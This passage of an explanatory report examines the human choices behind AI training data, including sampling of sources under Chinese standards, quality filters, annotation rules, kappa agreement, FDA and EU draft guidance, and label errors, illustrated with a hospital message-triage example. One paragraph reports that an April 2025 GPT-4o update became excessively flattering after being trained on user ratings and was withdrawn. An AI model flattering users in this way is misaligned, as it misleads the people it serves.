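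- The assessor reads at least 10% of the provider's records of source checks, from before and after collection. Every source above 5% must have stayed out.
- For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 items. At least 96% must be acceptable.
- For each type, software examines at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.
- If the provider gathered data itself, the assessor draws at least 1,000 items and looks for collection records, then checks 100 of them for material whose owner had forbidden collection.

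The standard gives no reason for the higher bar on automated checks. Perhaps keyword searches miss problems a reader would notice, so automated checks make the same data appear cleaner.

Judged by the six questions, this procedure is strong on the decision, the evidence, the threshold and the record, but weaker on who decides, because it names a person only for intellectual property. It also omits the number of items to sample from each source, which is a more serious gap than it first appears.

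### How much a sample can show

Suppose a provider examines 100 pages from a website and finds 5 prohibited ones. The website passes because its rate does not exceed the 5% limit, but another 100 pages might have contained 2 prohibited ones or 9. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. For 5 in 100, the interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%, so the website's true rate could be well below the limit or about twice as high as the limit.

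Larger samples narrow the range. For a bad share *p* in a sample of *n* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. If an assessor finds 80 bad items in 4,000, *p* is 0.02 and the standard error is about 0.0022. The true rate is then about 2%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. (The simple formula is unreliable for counts as low as 5, so the range of 2% to 11% comes from a corrected version, the Wilson interval.)

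A source in which 8% of the content is prohibited ought to fail. If the provider samples 20 items, the source passes when at most one of them is prohibited, which happens about 52% of the time. It passes about 18% of the time with 100 items and almost never with 1,000. Sampling again after collection helps considerably. The source passes two independent samples of 100 about 3% of the time, but it passes two samples of 20 about 27% of the time. Two providers could both follow the rule while one admitted many sources that the other rejected.

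The assessor's 4,000 items don't fill the gap, because they are drawn from all the text together. A source that supplies 1% of the text contributes about 40 of them. If 30% of that source were prohibited, it would add about 12 prohibited items to the sample, raising the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points, and the collection could easily pass with the source still in it.

The hospital could use the same procedure with its own criterion. It might want messages from three neighbouring clinics but reject any clinic where more than 5% of messages lost part of their text in transfer. If the team read 400 messages from one clinic and found 20 damaged, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. The team would have to decide in advance whether to accept the clinic, reject it or read more messages after a result like that. Otherwise people will tend to resample the sources they want to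 keep.

### A precise procedure with a political criterion

The arithmetic depends on reviewers agreeing on what to count. GB/T 45654 lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content. Many would be familiar anywhere, such as discrimination by age or sex, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. But the list also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and "harming the national image".

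CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, reads the standards as reflecting the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A random sample and a numerical limit make the decision repeatable, but they don't make the criterion neutral. They may even make it more effective at excluding content, because the rule applies to whole sources. If reviewers judged that 6% of a newspaper's articles harmed the national image, a provider would have to exclude the entire newspaper, including the articles the reviewers found acceptable.

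The category is also vague enough that one reviewer could count 2 violations in 100 articles about a failed dam and another could count 12 in the same articles. Under the standard, providers must establish a basis for identifying each kind of risk in a model's answers, so much of the judgement lies in documents that each company writes for itself. CSET adds that it is unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards while racing to develop new models.

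The procedure is still useful to others. Many projects would improve by sampling twice, setting a limit in advance and keeping records of rejected sources. But anyone who adopts it should check how it defines a bad item before relying on the percentage.

### What to filter out

Developers also filter the data within the sources they admit. Some filters remove prohibited content, and others select for quality. Selecting for quality involves just as much choice as removing prohibited content, though it sounds more technical.

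In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter is a classifier that its developers trained on random web pages and on examples of good text from Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended by Reddit users. It then scored other pages by how closely they resembled the good examples. The rebuilt version distinguished the two kinds of text with 92% accuracy.

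The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas received higher scores. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values, for example, was associated with a one percentage point rise in a school's average score, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

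The filter's scores did not match other notions of quality. It gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, and it scored prize-winning non-fiction higher than prize-winning poetry and plays. In essays from an English test, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Like the healthcare software that predicted cost, the filter did what its makers had trained it to do, and in both cases the important decision was the choice of target. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no universal standard of quality exists and ask developers to document their criteria and reasons.

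Developers now often give a language model a written criterion instead. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes this approach for a German model small enough to run on a phone. A larger language model rated a sample of texts from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a much simpler model learned from those ratings and scored the rest of the collection. Models trained on the rejected text did worst on German tests, so the filter was useful for improving test results. But someone still had to choose educational quality as the criterion. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that quality may be defined in several ways and compares two definitions, one of which favours text that resembles a textbook.

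People check these filters, usually on a small scale. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports a manual check of the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples. Such a check can expose a badly flawed filter, but it reveals little about the middle of the range, where the cut-off may fall.

A sample labelled by hand is a better check. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic language model, reports that two quality classifiers achieved high accuracy on one set of texts but correctly identified none of the high-quality ones. This can happen when good texts are rare. If 95 of 100 texts are poor, a classifier that rejects everything is right 95% of the time. The developers found the fault by comparing the classifiers' results with human labels, then confirmed it on 52 texts, half good and half poor.

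The hospital's quality filter might be one line of code that removes messages of fewer than ten words. It would remove "ok thanks" and "test", but also urgent messages such as "cant breathe since last night".

### A filter with its choices on view

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller account of a filter and its effects. They wanted to build language models that anyone could download but that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They started with a set of scientific papers that experts had sorted into hazardous and general biology.

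A language model extracted specialist terms from the hazardous papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 of these terms. They treated any document containing at least two of the terms as suspect. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. The strong filter discarded every suspect document. A weaker filter scored the suspect documents with a small classifier and discarded only those that scored above a threshold.

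The list of terms caught 98% of hazardous documents in a test that included ordinary web pages, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier reduces the number of harmless documents removed, and its threshold determines how much data is lost. A threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 removed about 5% of the documents prepared for the last phase of training, while a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. The researchers chose the lower threshold for their main experiments because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones.

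They then trained models from scratch with and without the filters. On questions about hazardous biology where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strongly filtered one 24%. In a multiple-choice version, the score fell from 43% to 35%. The average over four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, though they could still use hazardous information included in a question.

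These results are good evidence that removing documents can remove knowledge. The reporting is just as valuable for the study of human judgement, because O'Brien and colleagues published the threshold, the share of documents removed, the errors in both directions and the preference behind the choice. A medical school that wanted a model to know more virology could see which number to change and roughly what effect that would have.

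Their account has one gap. The people who assembled the hazardous papers used their own keyword list and did not publish it, so a reader can check almost every later step of the filter but has to take part of the original definition of "hazardous" on trust.

### How much of each source to use

After filtering, a team decides the proportions in which to combine the data. Even GB/T 45654 is vague here. It requires a provider to have several sources for each language and each type of data. A provider that uses data from outside mainland China must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and assessors check that the proportion is reasonable, but the standard gives no figure for it.

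The right mixture depends on the purpose. For their last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues used 50% web pages, 23% academic papers, 17% examples of following instructions, 7% Wikipedia and 3% questions and answers from StackExchange. They included more science than the published mixture they used as a template, because the unfiltered model had to know a fair amount of biology for the comparison with the filtered models to be informative. When the filter removed documents, they added other scientific text to keep the share of science about the same. Otherwise, a fall in biology scores might only have reflected a smaller share of science in the training data.

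A strict filter can leave so little text that developers must decide whether to repeat it. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* tested filters that kept only the best 10% or 20% of text. For Arabic, this left too little, so the developers repeated the remaining text ten or five times, respectively. In the other languages, the model trained on each piece of text at most twice.

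The hospital will face this with its oldest patients. If 150 of its 10,000 messages come from people over eighty, the team could count each of them four times and raise their share from 1.5% to nearly 6%. These messages would have more influence on the model, but the team would still have only 150 examples of how people over eighty describe their symptoms. Collecting another 450 messages from this age group would be better, but it would take longer.

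### Signs that the choice has gone wrong

Mistakes in data often go unnoticed until much later in development. In a 2021 interview study, Sambasivan and colleagues called the resulting chains of failure "data cascades". They found that organisations undervalued data work, even in high-stakes projects, and that early neglect led to failures in the finished model.

Later interviews suggest that the problem has persisted. *Behind the Algorithm* (Ziv and Nakash, 2025) draws on interviews with 74 senior AI and data professionals in several countries. The head of data at a large pharmaceutical company said that teams often finish cleaning a dataset before discovering that it is irrelevant, which sometimes wastes millions of dollars. This is a fairly clear sign that nobody tested the data against the target first. Another interviewee's company makes sensors that detect water leaks. Its model mistakes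 households' unusual water use during the Super Bowl for leaks.

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026, more than half of them working on cars and other safety-critical systems. One participant analysed vehicle crash data. The most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment, so their data never arrive. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that, by the participant's estimate, account for 95% of fatal accidents. A larger sample would not help, because the most severe crashes would still be missing from it.

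The hospital's proxy has the same defect. A patient who writes on Friday and dies at home on Saturday never visits the emergency department, so the message would count as not urgent in the records.

Checking data with a model can also hide errors. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that the team trains a model on its labels, runs it over all the data and re-examines the items where the prediction and the label differ most. This finds many mistakes that nobody would have time to look for. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so it will probably repeat any mistake the labellers make consistently, and a close match between predictions and labels is then weak evidence that the data are sound.

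Several participants also described a gap in responsibility. Each team could explain its own source, model or check, but no role covered the connections between them, and a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. The interview sample is too small and too weighted towards the car industry to show how common this is. A hospital team can check for the gap in a few minutes by asking who would have to answer if a patient came to harm because the filter had deleted a message. If three people each name somebody else, responsibility is unclear.

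### What the record must contain

Anyone who reviews these choices later will depend on what the team wrote down. A draft of a companion Chinese standard on training data, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), requires a provider to record the web address of each site, or the name of each dataset and the organisation it came from, and to keep the contract or licence. The provider must also record the origin of every item and the results of its checks for prohibited content. For AI-generated text used to refine a model, it records the version of the model and the date. Assessors compare a sample of the data with the recorded addresses. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text by that November.

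With such a record, an assessor could trace a suspicious item to its source but could not find out why the provider wanted it. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Gebru and colleagues, proposes a fuller record that includes a dataset's composition, how people collected it and what they intended it for. Gopinath and colleagues would extend such records to machine-made labels and synthetic data, and tie each record to a particular use, because data good enough for training may not be good enough for testing.

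Large developers have published much less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they judged the result.

The hospital would need to record its reasons and the options it rejected, as well as the data it kept, so that others could check its choices. The entries below are invented.

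| Decision | What to record | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The proxy, what it stands for, the alternatives and how results differed between groups | Emergency visit within two days, standing for urgency; compared with nurses' verdicts on 300 messages, by age and distance from the hospital |
| Sources | Origin, permission, dates, who is missing, sample sizes and results, including rejected sources | Three clinics considered, 400 messages read from each, one clinic rejected with 31 damaged messages |
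| Filter | The rule, its threshold, the share removed from each group and a sample of removed items | Messages under ten words removed: 6% of all messages, 11% from patients who needed an interpreter |
| Mixture | Each source's share before and after weighting, with the reason | Patients over eighty raised from 1.5% to 6% until the team collects more messages |
| Authority | Who made each decision, when, and who can reopen it | Target set by the head of nursing; patient safety committee can reopen it |

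Most of this takes minutes to write at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct later. The sample of removed items is the easiest part to skip, because the team has just decided it doesn't need those items. Without it, a reviewer would see only the remaining messages and could not discover that the ten-word rule had deleted the message from the patient who couldn't breathe.

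## Labelling data and settling disagreements

Once the hospital has chosen its messages, someone has to label each one as urgent or not urgent. The model will learn from these labels, and the team will probably test it against labels that the same people made in the same way, so testing can miss a mistake they all share. The most detailed public rules for this work are in a Chinese national standard on generative AI. The US medical device regulator has drafted a useful list of what manufacturers should disclose about their labels. Neither text specifies what to do when two competent nurses read the same message differently.

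### From the labelling guide to the finished labels

A careful labelling project goes roughly in this order:

1. Write the labelling rules.
2. Choose the annotators and train them.
3. Have them label a small pilot set separately.
4. Measure how far they agree.
5. Revise the rules where they differed, and run another pilot.
6. Label the full set.
7. Have a second person review the labels.
8. Send disputed items to an arbitrator.
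9. Keep a record throughout.

The early steps take most of the thought and are the easiest to skip. The hospital's guide needs a definition of "urgent", but the nurses will learn more from its examples, especially borderline ones. A patient who missed yesterday's tablet and asks whether to take two today is a more useful example than a patient with crushing chest pain, whom nurses can classify without a guide. The guide should also include instructions for cases a nurse can't decide. Otherwise she will guess, and there will be no way to distinguish her guess from other labels.

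In training, each nurse could label thirty messages that the team has already discussed and explain any answer that differs from the team's. She will sometimes have misread the guide, but at other times she will have noticed a danger that the team missed, and the guide will have to change.

Two nurses then label the same 100 messages without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they differ on 15. In six of these, the patient is about to run out of an essential medicine, a situation the guide doesn't mention. In four, a nurse overlooked the last line of a long message. The other five are vague, such as "not right since the new tablets", and one nurse would phone the patient today while the other would wait until tomorrow. The team can add a rule about medicines and correct the four oversights, but a longer guide may not get the nurses to agree on the vague messages, because they weigh the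 same risk differently.

The next pilot needs new messages, since the nurses will remember the ones they argued about. The team should also record which version of the guide each label followed. Then, if the medicine rule is added in the third week, somebody can find and redo the earlier labels it affects.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The nurses gave the same answer to 85 of the 100 messages. That sounds high, but most messages are not urgent, so two people could agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It needs the full breakdown of the answers:

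| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: urgent | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Nurse A: not urgent | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each nurse kept her own rate of answering "urgent" but picked the messages at random. Here *p*ₒ is 0.85. Nurse A answers "urgent" 30% of the time and nurse B 25%, so by chance both would choose "urgent" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the messages and "not urgent" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Adding these gives a *p*ₑ of 0.60, and kappa is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

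Whether 0.625 is good enough is a matter of judgement. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale rates 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", though they admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. McHugh, writing for health researchers in 2012, rated 0.60 to 0.79 as only "moderate". The pilot's 100 messages are also too few to distinguish a mediocre guide from a good one, because the approximate 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.45 to 0.80. With 400 messages and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.54 to 0.71.

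Kappa also depends on how common urgent messages are. Suppose the nurses' 15 disagreements still split 10 and 5, but both answer "urgent" only twice and "not urgent" 83 times. They still agree on 85 messages, but chance agreement rises to 0.83 and kappa falls to 0.13. A team that fixes a minimum kappa in advance should therefore also fix the mix of messages and look at the raw counts. In the original pilot, at least one nurse marked 35 messages as urgent and the two agreed on only 20 of those, which may be the most useful figure for a hospital worried about missed emergencies.

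Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high, since nurses can agree perfectly while following a guide that leaves out patients who don't have enough medicine.

### China's standard for labelling

China's standard on labelling data for generative AI is GB/T 45674. English-language readers have mostly had to rely on the April 2024 draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. When CSET published its translation of that draft in October 2025, it had not seen a public copy of the final text. A full copy is now available in Chinese. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, and it differs from the draft in ways that matter. (SAMR is the State Administration for Market Regulation.)

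Both versions divide the work among four roles. An annotator labels the items and a reviewer checks the labels. When annotators disagree, or somebody disputes a label, an arbitrator makes the final decision. A supervisor oversees the whole activity, spot-checks every other role, and deals with security risks.

Under the draft, nobody could hold two of these roles in the same task. The final version only forbids one person from both labelling and reviewing. An annotator could therefore arbitrate a dispute over their own label, which defeats much of the purpose of having an arbitrator. A small team may struggle to find four people, but it could still keep arbitrators from ruling on their own labels.

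The standard requires annotators to pass an exam after training. The exam covers the law, the labelling rules, the tools, data security and the ability to recognise risks. Annotators must retrain and sit another exam periodically, and the final text also requires this when the rules change significantly. Anyone who fails loses permission to label.

The rules for checking depend on the purpose of the label. Functional labels train a model to carry out a task, such as describing Beijing to a tourist. Safety labels train it to respond acceptably to risky requests, such as a question about where to download pirated software. For functional labels, people check a sample from each batch. Inaccurate items go back for relabelling, and illegal content voids the whole batch. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, and the batch is void if more than 5% of them fail the safety check. SAMR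 also requires manual checkers of finished labels to come from outside the group that worked on the batch.

The 5% rule is clear, but it puts the reviewer in an awkward position. In a batch of 1,000 safety labels, 50 failures are acceptable. A reviewer who rejects a 51st label discards 949 good ones, and her employer may have paid for all of them. The standard doesn't specify batch size. Smaller batches limit the loss but leave the result more to chance. If 4% of an annotator's labels are bad, about one in five of her batches of 100 will fail, compared with about one in twenty batches of 1,000.

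The draft also recommended that safety labels make up at least 30% of the labels for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The final text recommends that they make up 3% of all labels, with at least 200 for each kind of risk. GB/T 45654, the broader standard on generative AI services, lists 31 kinds of risk, so the per-risk minimum comes to 6,200 labels, which is more than 3% of any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 labels.

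GB/T 45654, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has shorter rules on annotators. The final text requires at least an annotator and a reviewer, and one person cannot fill both roles in the same task. The table compares the three texts.

| | GB/T 45674, draft | GB/T 45674, final | GB/T 45654, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Annotator, reviewer, arbitrator, supervisor | The same four | At least annotator and reviewer |
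| Combining roles in one task | Forbidden | Allowed, except labelling with reviewing | Allowed, except labelling with reviewing |
| Review of safety labels | Every label, by at least one reviewer | The same | The same |
| When a batch is void | Over 5% of safety labels fail, or functional labels contain illegal content | The same | Functional labels contain illegal content |
| Recommended amount of safety labels | 30% of labels for fine-tuning | 3% of all labels, and 200 per risk | No figure in its labelling rules |
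| Disputed labels | Arbitrator decides or sends the item back | Arbitrator decides, sends it back or discards it | No procedure in its labelling rules |

The "T" in each standard's number means that it is recommended rather than compulsory. But GB/T 45654 supports the registration of generative AI services in China, so companies have a practical reason to follow it.

SAMR's most precise requirements are for record-keeping. When someone corrects a label, the record must show both versions, who made each one and when, and a further check must follow. The hospital could use this record to discover that one doctor had changed 200 labels from urgent to not urgent in a single afternoon. The standard also requires a record of each arbitration but does not explicitly require the arbitrator's reasons, which another doctor would need to challenge the decision.

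The standard has a larger gap earlier in the process, because it doesn't require two people to label the same item and sets no minimum level of agreement. If only one person labels each item, nobody can see where annotators would disagree, and the arbitrator sees only the labels that someone disputes. The hospital would have to add double labelling itself, at least for a sample of items.

Its examples also avoid hard cases. In the draft, the bad answer to the tourist's question was a short, accurate but dull description of Beijing, and sensible annotators might well have disagreed about it. In the final version, the bad answer is to go to Nanjing instead. The new example is easier to understand but helps annotators less with the answers they are likely to disagree about.

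The assessment method also came to rely more on paperwork. The draft had assessors choose annotators at random and test their understanding through interviews or other methods. The final version drops the interviews and has assessors examine training records, exam results, system logs and the labels themselves.

### What US regulators want to know about the labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wants enough information to judge a manufacturer's labels but doesn't tell the manufacturer how to organise the labelling. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft, non-binding guidance on what to submit when seeking permission to sell a device that uses AI. It defines a reference standard as "the best available representative truth" about each patient or case. This could be a laboratory result for some devices,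 but for the hospital's messages it would have to be the opinion of clinicians.

When a reference standard rests on clinicians' opinions, the manufacturer should report:

- how many clinicians took part, and their qualifications
- what information they had about each case, and the protocol they followed for grading it
- whether they could see one another's answers
- how the manufacturer combined or reconciled their answers
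- how much clinicians differed from one another, or from themselves on a second reading, and whether that variation is normal for the task
- how uncertain the reference standard is, and what happened to unclear or missing cases.

Several of these would expose weaknesses that a single accuracy figure hides. For example, the hospital's nurses might label messages with the patient's full medical record open, although the model sees only the message. A nurse who can see that the patient had a stroke in March would read "Feeling dizzy again" differently. The model would then look worse than it is, or the team might realise that the model needs the record too.

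Under the draft's separate list for annotation, manufacturers should describe the annotators' expertise, training and instructions, the methods for checking labels and resolving disagreements, and the plan for dealing with wrong labels. The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions. China's standard has no such recommendation. Double labelling has little value when annotators can see each other's labels, because a nurse who knows that a senior colleague chose "not urgent" may simply agree.

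But the draft gives no figures for agreement. Variation between clinicians should be "within commonly accepted standards" for the task. This helps with measuring a tumour on a scan, where such standards may exist, but much less with deciding whether a worried patient can wait until Monday to be seen. The guidance also lets the manufacturer decide who settles disputed cases, as long as it reports the method.

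The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list but now ranks it among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

### Whether disagreement is noise or information

When annotators disagree about a label, some researchers treat the disagreement as noise that hides a correct answer. They recommend collecting several labels for each item and keeping the majority label. Others treat the disagreement as information about how people see things differently, which is lost when only the majority label is kept.

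Majority voting works well for correcting slips. If three nurses each label 90% of messages correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. Voting fails when the nurses share a misunderstanding, because they will unanimously choose the wrong label.

Medicine provides good evidence that experts often disagree because somebody has missed something. In a 2018 study of retinal photographs, Krause and colleagues compared majority votes with the answers specialists reached after discussing the images. The most common cause of a difference, at 36%, was that the majority had missed a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), which is an error rather than a difference of perspective. But this result also counts against voting, since discussion found what the majority had overlooked.

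The evidence on the other side comes mostly from tasks that involve values or taste. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate text in African American English as toxic. A majority vote on such items therefore partly reflects which annotators took part. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, examined disagreements over which of two chatbot answers was better. Most came from causes such as an unclear request or different tastes in style, not from annotators' mistakes. Models trained on these choices in the usual way could not distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow majority.

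Some researchers therefore train models on the whole spread of answers. If two out of three nurses choose "urgent", the training target is 0.67 instead of 1. In Learning with Disagreements, a research competition that held its third round in 2025, entrants predict either this spread or each annotator's answer.

Preserving the spread has limits. With three nurses, the target can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, which is a crude measure of opinion. A careless nurse also affects it as much as a thoughtful one. The hospital still has to put each message in one queue or the other, and keeping the disagreement in the training data postpones that choice until the team sets the score above which a message counts as urgent.

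The two schools are probably right about different items, so the task is to tell those items apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a statistical method that can help, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried a more direct approach in 2024. They asked annotators to explain each label and later to judge the explanations, including their own. If an annotator no longer accepted any of her reasons for a label, the researchers counted the label as an error. If she still accepted at least one, they treated the disagreement as genuine. A hospital could do this with its 15 disputed messages in an afternoon.

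When labellers genuinely differ, choosing a voting rule means deciding which mistakes matter more. Suppose three nurses each miss 10% of urgent messages and each wrongly flag 10% of the others, independently. A majority vote reduces both rates to 2.8%. If a single vote for "urgent" is enough, the nurses miss 0.1% of urgent messages but wrongly flag 27.1% of the rest. Someone responsible for patients should choose between these rules before labelling starts, and the team should keep every nurse's original answer alongside the final label. Storing the answers costs almost nothing, and without them nobody can try a different rule later.

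### Who judges the answers of language models

Language models raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because many of their labels record preferences. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine of the system's outputs for each request. A separate reward model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

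The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45, ignoring ties. OpenAI had chosen these contractors partly because their answers matched the researchers' own on a test. A separate group, which OpenAI had not screened and whose work was not used in training, agreed about 77% of the time, which is some evidence that the agreement was not a result of screening.

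For most comparisons, though, OpenAI paid for only one contractor's opinion. The paper acknowledged that more labels per item would have helped identify where contractors disagreed. The researchers also decided how to rank competing principles, rather than leaving this to the contractors whose preferences the model was learning. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. These instructions probably mattered more than many of the contractors' individual rankings.

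Developers increasingly pay specialists to label data, because an ordinary contractor can't tell whether an answer about tax law or organic chemistry is right. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work, reported in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 people on its platform, earning over $85 an hour on average. Some experts now write marking criteria instead of comparing answers, as physicians have done for medical questions. Models also supply many of the labels that people used to provide.

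A specialist makes fewer factual mistakes, but expertise doesn't settle how to rank competing values. In Buyl and colleagues' example of the tired patient, a doctor knows better than a layperson how likely a brain tumour is, but has no special authority on whether an answer should prioritise calming the patient over mentioning a tumour.

Users provide judgements too, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding these ratings as a training signal. The new version was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the new signal had weakened an existing one that kept flattery in check. Users rate answers without a labelling guide, training or a reviewer. Their ratings are evidence of what pleases them, and the developer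 still has to decide how much weight to give that.

### Label errors

Some labelling errors remain after checking. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues searched for them in the test sets of ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They trained models to flag items whose labels differed from the models' predictions, then asked people to review those items. The reviewers confirmed about half as errors. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that had shaped a decade of research. If the share of mislabelled images had been slightly larger, a large model would have outscored a smaller one on the original labels, even though the smaller one did better on the corrected labels.

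Tests for language models have similar faults. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues had experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

Harder questions are no more reliable, because fewer people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. According to FutureHouse, the exam's reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers then reviewed a similar group of questions and arrived at about 18%, which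 they called expert disagreement.

A few wrong labels can reverse the hospital's decision. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test messages are truly urgent, but 5 of them are labelled as not urgent and 10 others are labelled as urgent. Only 1.5% of the labels are wrong, but a perfect model would find just 95 of the 105 messages labelled urgent. It would score 90.5% and fail a pass mark of 95%.

The arbitrator should re-read the messages on which the model and the label differ, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, and should see every message without either answer attached. As with training data, re-reading only the disagreements misses the mistakes that the model and the nurses share. On a test, it also inflates the model's score, because each correction raises it.

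## Designing tests and grading results

The hospital has trained a model on most of its labelled messages and kept the rest for a test to measure its detection rate and count its false alarms. Before running the test, the team has to choose which messages to include, what counts as a correct answer, what score passes, who grades the answers, and who may see the test messages. If people make these choices carelessly or after seeing the results, even a precise score can be of little use.

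Some of the most detailed guidance on these choices comes from drug manufacturing, where inspectors have long expected companies to write down how they will test a process before testing it.

### The draft Annex 22

*Annex 22* is a proposed addition to the EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice, which drug makers follow to keep medicines safe and consistent. The European Medicines Agency drafted it jointly with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates. The draft applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials. These models must stay fixed while in use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from this critical work. For less critical work, it makes qualified staff responsible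 for ensuring that the output of such models is suitable.

The hospital doesn't make medicines, but the draft permits its kind of model, so the team could borrow the text almost clause by clause.

It would begin with the intended use. A manufacturer has to describe in detail what the model will do and what data it will receive, including rare variations, known limitations and likely errors. The manufacturer also divides the data into subgroups where that makes sense, for example by site, equipment or severity of defect. An expert in the process, whom the draft calls a subject matter expert, is responsible for making sure the description is adequate. At the hospital, a senior nurse would do this and might point out that some messages come from relatives, some mix two languages and some break off mid-sentence. If nobody lists the relatives' messages, the test may contain none, and nobody will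 be able to tell from the score that they are missing.

The same expert is responsible for the acceptance criteria, the results that the model must reach to pass. Someone must approve both these criteria and the description of intended use before acceptance testing starts. The draft therefore specifies who sets the threshold and when, which general frameworks mostly leave open. But it doesn't specify who the approver is, so a literal reading could allow the expert to approve her own criteria. Drug companies usually have a separate quality department that would object to this. The hospital would have to find someone else to do so.

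### No worse than the process it replaces

Annex 22 leaves manufacturers to set the pass marks, which should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A manufacturer must therefore know how well that process performs, and many organisations have never measured theirs.

The hospital could take 1,000 old messages, look up which ones the duty nurse dealt with the same day, and compare her choices with the verdicts of two doctors who read the messages later without time pressure. Suppose the doctors judge 100 messages urgent, and the nurse had picked out 92 of those along with 30 that could have waited. The model would then have to find at least 92 of the 100. The hospital needs the doctors' verdicts because if it treated the nurse's choices as the correct answers, she would score 100% by definition and no model could score higher.

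The rule is harder to apply when a model improves on one measure and gets worse on another. A model that finds 95 of the urgent messages but raises 200 false alarms does better than the nurse on the first measure and far worse on the second. The draft doesn't specify whether a model has to meet the rule on every measure, so the expert has to decide how much of the nurses' time it is worth spending to find the three extra patients. The draft also allows criteria to differ between subgroups but doesn't specify whether the rule applies within each one. The hospital should probably apply it to each group, because a gain among fluent English writers could otherwise hide a loss among patients who need an interpreter.

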